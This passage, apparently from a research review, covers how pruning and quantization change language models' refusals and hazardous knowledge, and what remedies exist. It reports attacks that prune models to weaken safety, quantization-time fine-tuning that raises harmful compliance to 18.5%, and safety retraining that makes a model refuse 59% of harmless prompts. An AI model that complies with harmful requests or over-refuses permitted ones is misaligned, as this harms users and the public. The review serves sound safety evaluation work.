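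Sadhu and colleagues' own method edits only selected layers and enlarges small changes enough to cross a quantization boundary. On questions about biological hazards, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.3% to 43.0%, and quantization lowered it further to 39.0%. The general knowledge score fell by 3 points. Qwen3-8B forgot much less in the cyberattack test, where its accuracy fell only to 49.7% before quantization and 46.4% after.

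Refusals might become less frequent in the same way if safety training also makes small changes. But Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B refused more, whereas losing safety training should make a model refuse less, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

### Remedies and their side effects

None of these studies changed only the calibration text and then measured refusals. Fu and colleagues came closest, but they tested truthfulness. They replaced half of Wanda's calibration passages with text based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. Accuracy rose with two kinds of classifier and fell with the other two, always by less than a point. The pruned model gave slightly more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, but the calibration text had been written from that test's own questions and answers.

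Keeping more weights in selected layers worked better. Fu and colleagues removed fewer weights from layers whose activations separated true from false statements well, and adjusted the early layers to protect unusually important weights. With ordinary web text, this raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points with all four classifiers at the same overall sparsity.

Training a pruned model on safety examples can restore refusals, but it can also make the model refuse too many harmless prompts. Dhoka and colleagues pruned Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones, and then retrained it on its own earlier answers. When a sixth of the training text came from safety data, the model again refused most unsafe prompts, but also 59% of harmless ones. With no safety data, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Despite this difference, a score that averages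 success on the two kinds of prompt was almost the same in both cases.

Training a model while quantizing it adds a separate safety risk. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama-2-7B with AQLM, which fine-tunes the model as it quantizes. They used ten harmless conversations as the training text. The share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 0.3% to 18.5% at 4 bits and 17.1% at 8 bits. Since rounding to 8 bits normally does little damage, most of the increase probably came from the fine-tuning.

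**Protecting selected weights.** Chen and colleagues leave most of the quantized weights unchanged and retrain only those that matter most for safety, so that the model favours the kind of answers the original model gave. They report that this restores safety to about the original level with little loss of usefulness. The method requires a special set of safety examples and another round of training.

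In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) train a model in advance to refuse harmful requests without depending on a small group of neurons. This lowered the success rate of some attacks by up to 90% and largely preserved the model's general abilities. The attacks deliberately pruned the model to weaken its safety, so the benefit for ordinary compression is less certain.

**Changing the quantization objective.** *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the quantized model to stay close to the chat model and away from the version before safety training, using ordinary Wikipedia text and no safety examples. The table gives scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, with 4-bit weights and activations.

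| Model | Before safety training | Chat model | Best standard method | Wee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The gain is substantial only for LLaMA-3.1-8B, where perplexity rose slightly, from 8.29 to 8.41. On the other two models, average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 1.1 and 0.6 points. The LLaMA-3.1-8B gain may also be overstated, because Wee and colleagues used the same model and test to choose how strongly to push away from the earlier version. With a slightly weaker push, the score was 58.1.

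Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows, and otherwise comparing each compressed version with its original on the same prompts. Measuring likelihood is not a safe substitute for this comparison, because a version of Llama-3.2-3B with only half the rounding error predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original but complied 5.8 points less often. In Kaya's first test, 8-bit rounding changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate, so single answers are unreliable and a test needs many prompts. It also needs harmless prompts to detect over-refusal.

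Kadadekar offers a first check that takes less work, which measures how much the wording of a model's refusals has changed. It identified all nine flagged versions and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed versions. But Kadadekar tuned the check on the same versions, and it cleared none of the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ, so it would not have saved any testing for those formats.
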